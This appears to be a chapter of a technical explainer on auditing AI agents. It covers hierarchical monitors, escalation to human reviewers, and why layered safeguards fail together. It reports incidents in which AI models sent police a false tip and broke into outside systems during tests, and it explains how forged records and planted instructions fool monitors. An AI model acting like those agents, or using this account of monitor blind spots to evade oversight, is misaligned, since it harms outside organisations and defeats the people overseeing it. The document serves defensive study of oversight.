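According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. A gate that enforced exactly these instructions could have checked the submission of the false tip and still allowed it, because the rules did not capture the harm.

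Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that the police didn't know about the incident until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the submission. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The police put the delay in detecting and reporting the incident at two months and called it "unacceptable".

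Сизов's *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports that Anthropic discovered the cases during a review of its models' activity that began in July. Anthropic could quote the false tip word for word, so a record of it evidently existed, and the delay was in finding that record and acting on it.

Anthropic had already struggled to find the right records after an earlier and more serious group of incidents, in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of sessions in which it believed a model could have had internet access. The search found three incidents but left out some sessions that also had access. Those sessions included a fourth incident,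 from January, which Anthropic found only in August while collecting records for an outside evaluator. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as severe.

By the end of August, Anthropic had also added a real-time classifier to its tests, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The classifier looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it flags an action, it blocks the tool call before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Even if the classifier had been running in July, it probably would not have stopped the false tip, because visiting live websites was part of the model's task.

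In the October report, Anthropic announced that it had gone further and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It is also changing its training to make the behaviour less likely. Turning off access protects outside websites even if the monitoring misses something, but it also prevents Anthropic from testing its models on the live web. A company whose agents need the web for their work could not do the same.

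## Auditing at several levels

As the false police tip showed, a log prevents nothing until somebody examines it, and no company can have people read everything its agents do. Many designs therefore arrange audits in a hierarchy. An audit checks an agent's actions or records against a rule or the user's intent, before or after the actions take effect.

### Scope and strength

"Hierarchical" auditing can mean two things. In some designs, the levels differ in scope, with the lowest examining one action, the next a whole session, and the highest many sessions together. In others, they differ in the strength of the auditor, starting with a fixed rule and moving up to a small model, a stronger model, and finally a person. Scope and strength can vary independently. For example, a simple rule can count refunds across a month of sessions, and a person can spend an hour reviewing a single refund.

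For the shop's support agent, each wider scope reveals something that the narrower one cannot:

| Scope | Problem it can reveal | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| One action | A $240 refund to a gift card that did not pay for the order | The proposed refund and the order |
| One session | Two $40 refunds for the same lamp, the second after the customer complained again | The earlier steps of the session |
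| Many sessions | A dozen accounts that each claim a broken $40 lamp in nearly the same words | Records from all the accounts |

Attackers can exploit a monitor's narrow scope. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes attackers who split a harmful task across many agent sessions and user accounts, so that each piece looks harmless to a monitor that checks one session at a time. The paper proposes a monitor that compares many conversations while they are still in progress.

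Audits with a wider scope usually detect problems later. The lamp claims form a pattern only after several have arrived. If the shop holds the fifth claim for investigation, it has already paid the first four refunds, worth $160.

Using auditors of different strengths mainly saves money and time. Suppose the shop has 2,000 sessions a day and a person needs five minutes to review one. Reviewing them all would take about 167 hours a day. If cheaper auditors escalate only 1% of the sessions to a person, the reviews take an hour and 40 minutes a day.

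### What has to go right

A hierarchy of audits prevents harm only if four premises hold:

1. The evidence of a problem survives until it reaches the level that needs it.
2. The lower levels escalate the right cases.
3. The higher levels judge those cases better than the lower levels did.
4. Somebody acts on the result in time.

The rates in the second and third premises multiply. If the lower level escalates 80% of harmful cases and the higher level recognises 90% of those it receives, the hierarchy catches 72% of harmful cases (0.8 × 0.9). A perfect auditor at the top would raise this only to 80%, because the other 20% never reach it.

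### Summaries of summaries

Anthropic built a system to monitor computer use, a feature released in October 2024 that lets Claude operate a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard, at several levels of scope. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. The click is the same in both cases, so a classifier that scores one interaction at a time has little evidence to tell them apart.

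The system works in four steps:

1. A model condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, into a few hundred tokens that cover the user's intent and any real-world results.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern, with references to typical interactions.
3. The model also assigns the report to a harm category, which determines whether a person reviews it.
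4. If the reviewer agrees that the report suggests a violation, they read the original interactions it refers to and a random sample of the user's others.

The model can report harms that nobody listed in advance because it writes a description instead of a score. In one case, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions did not mention such purchases.

To test the first step, Anthropic's staff compared summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to decide whether there was harm, and 98% complete enough. These are good results, but the test compared each summary only with its own interaction. "The customer received $40 for a damaged lamp" is an accurate and complete summary of one refund, but it leaves out the customer's wording, which connects the dozen claims. The shop could reduce this loss by storing details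 such as the wording and the card number with each summary.

The reports on overall patterns are harder to test. Sumers and colleagues adjusted the model's instructions by comparing its harm categories with reviewers' decisions, and they call the reports highly reliable, but they give no error rates. Reviewers opened the original interactions only after a report had suggested a violation, so they could find false alarms but not harmful users whose reports looked innocent.

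Grouping by user also limits what the system can find. Claims from a dozen accounts would end up in a dozen separate reports. To find patterns across many users, Anthropic has another system, Clio, which sorts summaries into clusters.

Anthropic's reviewers used the reports to issue warnings and bans. Excluding activity by known testers, the most harmful behaviour they found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. This is reassuring about the cases the system flagged, but it doesn't account for any serious misuse the system missed.

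### Rules that choose what a model audits

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) describes an auditing system with levels of increasing strength. Rules that need little compute select actions, which a model then examines before they run. Some rules check only the proposed action, such as its type or patterns in its text. Others detect sequences, such as an agent reading sensitive data and later sending something outside the company.

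The model auditor receives the selected action, the task and the agent's recent records, and rates the action as benign, suspicious or malicious. After one "malicious" rating or three "suspicious" ratings, the system flags the session, blocks the proposed action, shuts down the agent and keeps the auditor's explanation as an incident report.

Nobody wrote the final rules by hand. The starting point was a single rule that selects every action able to change something or send information out. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which was also the auditor, then revised the rules and the auditor's instructions over five rounds, using examples of earlier mistakes. The researchers kept a revision only if it improved this score:

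J = share of harmful sessions flagged − share of harmless sessions flagged − 0.1 × (audit cost ÷ starting cost)

The result was tested on 149 recorded sessions from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of office tasks. The agent had done something harmful in 81 of them.

| | Harmful sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Audits per session | Tokens per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model audits every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
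| Starting rule | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Revised rules and instructions | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

Compared with auditing everything, the revised system used 69% fewer tokens and halved the false alarms, but missed about nine more harmful sessions in every hundred. The starting rule did far worse despite running nearly three times as many audits, so the number of audits is a poor guide to protection.

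Auditing every action caught ten harmful sessions that the revised system missed. In five of these, the rules never selected the action that revealed the harmful behavior. Two of those actions were browser clicks, which the log recorded by page element number rather than button text, so no rule could have selected them based on what the agent clicked. In the other five sessions, the model examined the right actions but rated them too leniently.

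The detection rate also depends on the auditor's refusals. Of the 59 harmful sessions that the revised system flagged, 14 counted as detections only because Claude's built-in safeguards refused to process the audit request. The word "silently" in a task about taking screenshots caused one of these refusals. Treating a refusal as an alarm is sensible, but a refusal is not a judgement about the agent, and another version of the model might not refuse. Without these cases, the detection rate could be as low as 55.6%.

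False alarms varied even more. The same system flagged 5.9% of harmless sessions in the final test but 24.2% in an earlier check on other sessions. The difference matters because most real sessions are harmless. If 100 of a company's 10,000 sessions were harmful, the system would flag about 73 of those 100, along with roughly 580 harmless sessions at the lower rate or 2,400 at the higher one. Each false alarm would interrupt legitimate work, because a flag shuts down the agent.

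Zhang and colleagues replayed recordings, so the system did not stop anything. Some of its detections might have come too late in a live session, because eight of the 59 needed three "suspicious" ratings, and the first two suspicious actions would already have run by the third. The researchers also left out every session on which the benchmark's two sets of labels disagreed, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

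In two further simulations of several agents working together, the system flagged all 20 attacks at the harmful action itself and none of 20 harmless sessions. However, the harmless sessions were easy, and the rules selected only one action across all of them. Zhang and colleagues want future tests to include legitimate but sensitive operations.

### A simulated medical team

The next premise is that higher levels judge better. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, tested a hierarchy modelled on a hospital, where a nurse may refer a case to a doctor and the doctor to a specialist. In their system, usually shortened to TAO, all the staff are language models:

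1. One model decides which kinds of expertise a case needs, and another assigns each expert to one of three tiers.
2. Each expert in the lowest tier rates the risk, gives its confidence and recommends whether to escalate the case.
3. If any of these experts recommends escalation, or the tier as a whole does, the next tier decides whether to accept the case. It can also send the case back with comments.
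4. A final model reads all the opinions and makes the decision.

Higher tiers accepted 85% of the cases that the first tier tried to escalate and 70% of those from the second. The system chooses its experts at the start, so it cannot call in a new one if a case turns out to be harder than expected.

With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, TAO scored higher than every alternative, including single models, voting and debates between models. These are four of the five benchmarks:

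| Benchmark | TAO | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult medical prompts, appropriate answers | 64.6% | 60.6% |
| Questions about physical and mental health | 92.0% | 91.3% |
| Ethical choices in triage (who gets treated first) | 62.0% | 57.1% |
| Resistance to misleading images | 90.3% | 89.2% |

The advantage in triage is fairly clear, but the second and fourth differences are smaller than TAO's margins of error. The benchmarks test answers to medical questions, so a system that audits an agent's refunds or shell commands might benefit more or less from the same structure.

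The fifth benchmark, MedSafetyBench, is hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues describe its score as a measure of harmfulness, so lower should be safer, but they treat higher scores as better when reporting results. They may have reversed the scale without mentioning it. They also used MedSafetyBench to show that every tier contributes, because the score fell most when they removed the first tier and least when they removed the third. On the scale as described, those drops would mean that removing tiers made the system safer. The comparison between tiers is also uneven because the first had three experts and the third only one.

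Other tests compared the full system with versions that put all the experts in one tier. The full system's safety score was more than 3.2% higher, and the version with only third-tier experts did worst. TAO also made better use of additional models than simple voting. In triage, it reached 68.6% with six experts, while voting levelled off at about 63%. The comparison somewhat favours TAO, because TAO's figure is for the best arrangement of tiers the researchers found.

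For designers, the most useful result is that placing the strongest models in the lowest tier was almost as safe as using them everywhere, while placing them at the top was less safe. This fits how escalation works, since a harmful case that a weak first tier closes never reaches a stronger auditor. But the lowest tier handles every case, so using a strong model there gives up much of the saving that a hierarchy is meant to provide. Even with a cheap model throughout, TAO cost about six times as much per case as a single answer and took 19 seconds instead of 4.

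An option that needs less compute is a weak first level that escalates all uncertain cases, as in Claude Code's auto mode. A higher level can also do harm, though. Auto mode's second stage overturned some correct refusals along with the mistaken ones.

Kim and colleagues also tested TAO with human reviewers. Six doctors decided 20 triage cases themselves and then reviewed TAO's decisions. TAO alone was right in 8 cases (40%), and the doctors alone averaged 51.8%. With the doctors' feedback, TAO was right in 12 cases (60%). The feedback corrected four wrong answers and made no right answer wrong. An improvement of four cases in 20 could be chance, but TAO with feedback did at least as well as TAO or the doctors alone.

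The doctors often disagreed with one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.61 on whether a case needed human review, 0.26 on whether TAO's recommendation was appropriate, and −0.10 on whether it had dealt with the safety risks. When experts differ this much, the outcome of an escalated case depends partly on who reviews it.

TAO tended to refer cases to a person when its models were more confident. Most referrals with a confidence above 0.90 concerned cases that the models rated as high or critical risk. Referring cases because of the stakes is reasonable, since a confident model can still be wrong, but it gives no protection when a model confidently rates a dangerous case as low risk.

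### Audits that come too late

The break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests show what happens when the first three premises hold but the fourth does not. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the earliest of the three break-ins happened in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment, and had found all three by the next day. The evidence had been in the records for up to three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything.

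The incidents involved 6 of 141,006 test runs, so a small random sample would probably have missed them all. A random 1% of the runs would have had about a 6% chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of including at least one of the six. For most of its evaluations, Anthropic had been reviewing only a sample of the records, automatically and after the fact.

Even a daily audit of everything would probably have come too late to stop one of the incidents. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, believing that the registry was part of the test. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package in the hour or so before the registry's automatic checks removed it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used the passwords and keys it collected there to get further into the company's systems. An audit at a fixed time each day would have had about a 4% chance of falling within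 that hour.

By late July, Anthropic could only inform the organisations and help them repair the damage. A company can replace stolen passwords, but it cannot undo an intruder's access to its data. In the most serious incident, Claude had gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real records.

### Repair after an incident

If an audit finds a problem soon enough, software can carry out part of the repair. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) presents a system that checks for harm after every relevant step. Each rule specifies the tool that triggers the check, describes the incident and gives instructions for the repair. One rule applies whenever an agent runs Python code. If the agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder, it must delete the copy and confirm that no other sensitive files are exposed there.

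AIR then ends the task, because its state is already compromised, and has the agent use the audit to write a new rule. In later sessions, this rule blocks similar plans before the agent carries them out.

The tests used GPT-5 as a coding agent, a simulated household robot and an agent that operates a web browser. AIR detected more than 90% of incidents in each setting. Checking took 7 to 12 seconds on average and the repair another 11 to 26 seconds, which is far faster than a daily audit. On harmless tasks, the checks made the robot and the browser agent 40% to 44% slower. They raised no false alarms in 85 such tasks, but the browser agent completed only 8 of its 35, so there were fewer chances for a false alarm.

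Xiao and colleagues treated 18 of the 25 kinds of coding incident as irreversible, including deleting sensitive files and posting them online. Their results imply that AIR could try to reverse only 122 of 567 coding incidents, or about 22%. It repaired all 122, which is a strong result for reversible harm. The large share that it could not try to reverse is a strong argument for checking irreversible actions before they run.

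Agents repaired more incidents when they had instructions prepared in advance. The robot repaired 92% of its incidents with AIR's instructions and 81% when it had to work out a repair itself. The browser agent repaired 98% with the instructions and 77% without them. But the agent that caused an incident also decides whether one occurred and carries out the repair. An agent that misunderstood the task may misunderstand the damage too, and one under an attacker's control might report that nothing had happened. A separate auditor would be safer in such cases.

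The new blocking rules reduced repeat incidents. Each agent ran its own set of 100 tasks three times. The coding agent's incidents fell from 54 to 6 and then to 0, and the robot's fell from 67 to 5 and then to 2. Incidents are easier to prevent when the tasks are repeated than in new situations. The counts also don't include how many harmless plans the new rules would block, and a company that adds a rule after every incident could gradually make its agent useless.

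### People as the final level

Most audit hierarchies end with a person, who can find out facts that aren't in any record and take responsibility for a decision. That person must receive each case before the harm is done, have enough time to review it, and be able to stop the agent.

A company can estimate how many reviewers it needs from the number of false alarms. At the lower of the two false-alarm rates in Zhang and colleagues' tests, 10,000 sessions would produce about 650 false alarms. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 14 people a full working day. At the higher rate, the company would need about 50 people. If it has fewer, cases wait or reviewers hurry, and approval fatigue sets in.

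Anthropic describes this happening in its own work. Its models train in environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. Before and during training, automatic monitors look for flawed environments, such as those that let a model earn a high score without doing the task. A person had to decide on every environment the monitors flagged. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and flaws were accumulating faster than staff could filter or fix them. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use.

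In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to these environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. The case involves training rather than a deployed agent, but it is direct evidence that the top level of auditing can wrongly overrule a lower one. An organization could guard against this by requiring a written reason for each dismissal and having a second person check a sample of dismissals.

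Reviewers use their time better if the amount of review depends mainly on how much harm an action could do, whether anyone can reverse it, and how sensitive the data is. The shop could pay refunds under $50 to the original card immediately and have staff check them in batches each week. A larger refund, or one to a different card, would wait for approval. If an agent handles many cases well, the shop could raise the limit, though a good record with $40 refunds is limited evidence that the agent will handle $4,000 ones well.

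The shop also has to decide what happens when nobody answers. A refund can safely wait until morning, but a half-finished database move cannot, so the shop needs either a person on duty or a prepared fallback.

Finally, a reviewer adds little protection if they find a fraud at midnight but have to wait for a manager's permission to stop it. The stop control should work outside the agent, so that the agent cannot ignore or disable it. It should also let staff stop only some of the agent's actions. In the lamp fraud, for example, staff could suspend refunds to the suspected accounts while the agent continues to answer other customers. Ending the session may not be enough to stop a coding agent's work, because programs and other agents it has started can keep running.

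Anthropic's reviewers found the first records suggesting that Claude had reached the internet on 23 July, and the company stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. It did not yet know how many incidents there were or which organisations they had affected.

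## How the errors of several safeguards combine

Companies often use several safeguards at once. The shop might run a gate on every action, audit whole sessions each night and send the doubtful ones to a person. The added protection depends on which checks can stop an action by themselves and whether the checks make the same mistakes.

### Either can block, or both must agree

Suppose two reviewer models examine every proposed action, and each misses 10% of harmful actions and blocks 5% of harmless ones. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other.

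If either reviewer can block an action, a harmful action runs only when both miss it, so the miss rates multiply. A harmless action has to pass both reviewers, so false blocks accumulate. With miss rates m₁ and m₂ and false-block rates f₁ and f₂:

- combined miss rate = m₁ × m₂
- combined false-block rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)

If the gate blocks an action only when both reviewers object, the opposite happens:

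- combined miss rate = 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)
- combined false-block rate = f₁ × f₂

| Rule for blocking | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 10% | 5% |
| Either of two objects | 1% | 9.75% |
| Both of two object | 19% | 0.25% |
| At least two of three object | 2.8% | 0.7% |

Panels are appealing because a vote among three reviewers beats a single reviewer on both measures, but this holds only if the reviewers' errors are independent.

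Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action only if a second check confirms the first check's decision to block it. As expected, the second check reduced false blocks and increased misses. Anthropic's test results imply that it upheld only about 5% of the first check's false blocks, but also overturned about 11% of the correct blocks of overeager actions and 4% of the correct blocks of leaks.

Both stages use the same model and the same session, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Multiplying error rates from separate tests of each stage could give the wrong combined error rate. A designer needs to know how the second stage performs on the cases the first one refuses.

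### Cases that every reviewer misses

When errors are correlated, the simple product needs a correction. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers that examine the same input:

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. If each layer misses 10% of harmful actions, the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09ρ. With no correlation, 1% of harmful actions get past both layers. That share rises to 4.6% with a correlation of 0.4 and to 10% with a correlation of 1, in which case the second layer adds nothing.

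One source of correlation is a group of cases that no reviewer can recognise. For example, two reviewers that both rely on the shop's order record will both approve a refund if an attacker has forged that record. Suppose 5% of harmful actions are invisible to both reviewers in this way, and each still misses 10% overall. Each then misses all of the invisible actions and about 5.3% of the visible ones (0.05 ÷ 0.95). The share that both miss is:

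0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

Together, the two reviewers miss about 5.3% of harmful actions, more than five times the 1% they would miss if their errors were independent. Engineers call failures with a shared source, such as this blind spot, common-cause failures. Adding a third reviewer with the same blind spot lowers the miss rate to about 5.01%, and adding more like it cannot bring the rate below 5%.

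### Small risks over many steps

A low miss rate per action can still mean a considerable risk per session. Ray gives a formula for a session of *H* steps in which each proposal is harmful with probability *q* and the gate misses a share *m* of harmful proposals:

P(at least one harmful action runs) = 1 − (1 − qm)ᴴ

If an agent takes 100 steps, 1% of its proposed actions are harmful and the gate misses 10% of those, the chance that at least one harmful action gets through is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Without the gate, it would be about 63%. A second, fully independent gate with the same miss rate would reduce the risk from 9.5% to about 1%, but if both gates had the blind spot from the previous example, it would be about 5.1%.

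The formula assumes that the steps are independent and that a refusal does not change what the agent proposes next. Ray's own experiments with working agents showed that the second assumption often fails. Harmful proposals may also cluster. Suppose an attacker takes over one session in 100, and every proposal in that session is harmful while the other 99 contain none. On average, 1% of proposals are still harmful, but only 1% of sessions can suffer harm. In the attacked session, the gate has almost no chance of catching all 100 proposals (0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%).

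A guarantee for whole sessions is also hard to calibrate. Dividing a 1% risk limit among 100 steps gives each step a limit of 0.01%, and conformal calibration to that limit would require at least 9,999 known harmful actions. Ray notes that calibrating on whole sessions avoids this division.

### Rare harm and false alarms

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A reviewer with a recall of 90% and a false-block rate of 0.4% blocks 9 of the harmful actions and about 40 harmless ones. Fewer than one in five of the blocked actions are harmful, even though the reviewer judges more than 99% of all actions correctly.

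If 100 of the 10,000 actions were harmful, the same reviewer would raise 90 correct alarms and still about 40 false ones. A test set in which half the cases are harmful therefore greatly overstates how often alarms will be correct in ordinary use.

Adding a second, independent reviewer of equal quality that can also block actions would catch 0.9 more harmful actions on average and block about 40 more harmless ones. That is about 44 false blocks for each additional harmful action caught, even under ideal conditions.

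### How often models make the same errors

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether using models from different companies gives independent errors. It used nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 items, the models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct.

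The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes, meaning how many independent judges would provide as much information as *k* correlated ones:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For nine models this gives about 2.2. However many similar models joined the panel, it could not exceed about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine-model panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. On two other sets of 1,000 items, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

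Choosing models from different companies helped very little. Errors had a correlation of about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. The pair with the most correlated errors was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed. But even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only about 2.7 independent votes.

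Studies of other tasks also found many shared errors:

- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even across companies.
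- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3.

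These figures are good evidence that the errors of models from different companies are not independent, but most cannot be used in the formulas for safeguards. A reviewer that can only approve or refuse has one possible wrong answer in each case, so two reviewers that are both wrong always agree. The relevant measure is how often both are wrong on the same case, which Kohli measured but the multiple-choice agreement rates do not show.

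### Testing safeguards together

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested actual safeguards, although on a chatbot instead of an agent. They applied seven to Vicuna-7B, a small and fairly old model, and attacked it with 100 harmful requests. The strongest safeguard, a guard model, let through only 3% of the attacks on its own. The other six each let through between 65% and 75%.

If those six safeguards had failed independently, together they would have let through about 14% of the requests, but they let through 57%. Alotaibi and Ahmed also counted the requests that had got past all six when each was tested separately. That count predicted 47%, which was still too low. They also tested four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

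Combining safeguards also caused more false refusals than expected. When the seven layers were tested separately, 60 of 100 harmless requests were refused by at least one layer. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no layer refused alone. Some layers change the prompt or the response, which can affect how the model and the other layers react.

Several of the six weaker safeguards barely affected the attacks, so the experiment cannot show how well good safeguards would combine. It does show that testing safeguards separately can be misleading about both kinds of error. The guard model also missed 19% of the attacks generated by a different method, so even a single safeguard's miss rate depends on the attacker.

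### What makes an auditor independent

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that auditors of AI agents can be independent in three ways, and grade each from 0 to 3:

- **Principal independence** concerns who controls the auditor. Self-review gets 0, and an auditor that a regulator appoints, with enforceable access, gets 3.
- **Substrate independence** concerns shared technology. An auditor that runs on the same model, tools and hosting as the agent gets 0.
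- **Evidence independence** concerns who could have altered the records. The agent's own account gets 0, ordinary provider logs get 1, and tamper-evident records get 2 or 3.

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three grades, because an attacker needs only one weakness. A regulator's auditor therefore gets 0 if it uses the same model as the agent and relies on the agent's account of its actions.

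To show why shared technology matters, Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a common-shock model from reliability engineering. With probability γ, a fault defeats everyone who shares the technology. Otherwise, each auditor misses it independently with probability *q*. The chance that *k* auditors all miss it is:

γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ

The blind-spot example above uses the same calculation with γ = 5%. As *k* grows, the second term shrinks toward zero but γ remains, so in this model one independent auditor can be better than any number of auditors that share the agent's weaknesses.

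Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the idea to an agent that checks invoices against purchase orders. They compare two ways to audit it:

| Fault | Second agent from the same model family, ordinary logs | Different model and a fixed rule engine, tamper-evident records |
|---|---|---|
| A planted instruction in a supplier's note suppresses a warning | May find it, but tends to miss what the first agent missed | May find it, almost independently of the first agent |
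| A duplicate invoice has a different payee | May find it, with the same weakness | The rule engine finds it |
| An operator rewrites the log afterwards | Cannot find it | Finds it |
| The agent and its auditor secretly coordinate to hide a problem | Cannot find it | No shared vendor or tools through which to coordinate |

Adding more agents from the same family would not reveal that the log had been rewritten, because they would all read the same false record. It would help with planted instructions and duplicate invoices only when some agents in that family can detect the fault.

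### Which results are derived

The table follows from how Ghanem and Al-Bander define the audits and faults, and they calculate their numbers from assumed values. They assume that each agent misses 10% of faults and that 90% of those misses are shared, so a second agent from the same family would catch 9.9% of the planted instructions and duplicate invoices that the first agent missed. They also assume that the internal team reports 60% of what its agent finds, so the audit would find and report only 5.9% of them. Other plausible values give 2.0% to 15.7%. Nobody has measured these rates for real audits.

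The model also suggests that changing an auditor's technology matters more than changing who employs the auditor. An outside firm that uses the agent's own model family would find and report 8.9% of the faults it is worst at detecting. An internal team with different technology and stronger records would find and report 51.6%, or 30.6% under a less favourable assumption.

There may not be a fixed floor. Taiko Toeda, who replicated the calculations, pointed out that the correlation between two auditors is not enough to tell whether some faults escape every auditor or whether faults range gradually from easy to hard to detect. If each auditor misses 10% of faults and the correlation is 0.44, nine auditors would all miss 4.64% of faults under the common-shock model but only 0.94% under one model of gradual difficulty.

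Kohli's panel allows a rough comparison of the two models. Given the panel's average error rate and correlation, the common-shock model predicts that all nine models would be wrong on about 16% of items, while the gradual model predicts about 5%. Kohli found that all nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%); independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. This favours the gradual model, at least for a task without an attacker. An attack written to fool a whole model family could behave much more like a common shock.

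### Separate sources of evidence

*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) provides the most direct measurements for agents. In its experiment, an agent proposes to pay a supplier's invoice, and twelve small models, three from each of four families, decide whether the payment should go through. The three models in a family each check the payment against a different source, such as the invoice or the company's own record of the supplier.

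Attackers could make the models approve a fraud by tampering with a source, but each reliable attack affected only the models that read that source. Models from other families gave no protection if they read the same false document. In the shop's case, three reviewers that rely on the same delivery note would provide little more protection than one. A reviewer that checks which card was used to pay for the order would not depend on the note.

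Zanolini therefore compared two rules for approving payments. One requires a minimum number of approvals, and the other requires approvals from at least two models that read different sources. When four models read each source, the counting rule needs at least five approvals to withstand one false document, while the source rule needs only two. On new data, the rules were equally safe, but the source rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments and the best counting rule blocked 7.4%.

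Attacks that made models refuse correct payments spread differently, through the agent's written justification, which every model could read. A false security warning there led small models from all four families to refuse. Hiding the justification removed almost all of this effect. Three stronger models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, ignored such warnings in all but one case.

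The source rule also failed a worst-case test that Zanolini had specified in advance. One planted warning caused so many refusals that only readers of a single source still approved. No rule for combining the twelve models' decisions could be both safe and useful against every attack in the study. Adding a simple program that compares the payment's details with the records solved this problem, because persuasive text does not affect the program's result.

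These results apply to actions that someone can check against separate records. They also depend on the original request being legitimate, so a payment requested by a dishonest employee could pass every check.

### When another auditor is worth adding

Ghanem and Al-Bander's model has no penalty for false alarms, so more auditing always looks better. In practice, a weaker auditor may add mainly false alarms. In the earlier example with 10,000 actions, the first reviewer lets through 1 harmful action and about 9,950 harmless ones. Suppose a weaker auditor then catches half of the remaining harm and wrongly stops 5% of the harmless actions. On average, it prevents half a harmful action and raises about 500 false alarms. At two minutes per false alarm, staff would spend about 33 hours on false alarms for every harmful action prevented. This would make little sense for a $240 refund but might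 be worthwhile to prevent the loss of a customer database.

If the weaker auditor has the same blind spots as the first, it stops no additional harmful actions but still blocks about 500 harmless ones, so the share of harmful actions among those that run rises from about 1 in 9,950 to about 1 in 9,450. An extra model can also make a vote less accurate. When Kohli removed each of the panel's nine models in turn, the panel became more accurate in six cases.

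An auditor that is weaker overall can still be valuable if it catches what a stronger one misses. A program that compares bank account numbers cannot judge whether a purchase is sensible, but it can detect a changed account number that a persuasive email has led a strong model to accept. It will raise few false alarms if the records are up to date and the rule is correct. But a badly written rule can be worse than none, as Reddy and colleagues found with their baggage gate.

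The best way to judge a second auditor is therefore to test it on actions that the first one allowed. This requires harmful actions that the first auditor missed, which are scarce. If the first auditor misses 10% of harmful actions, a set of 100 provides only about 10 examples. A second auditor that catches 5 of those 10 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 24% to 76%.

A company can reduce the false alarms by using the second auditor only where mistakes would be serious. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 actions are irreversible, including 8 of the 10 harmful ones. If the weaker auditor examines only the irreversible actions that the first reviewer allowed, it prevents an average of 0.4 harmful actions instead of 0.5, but raises about 10 false alarms instead of 500.
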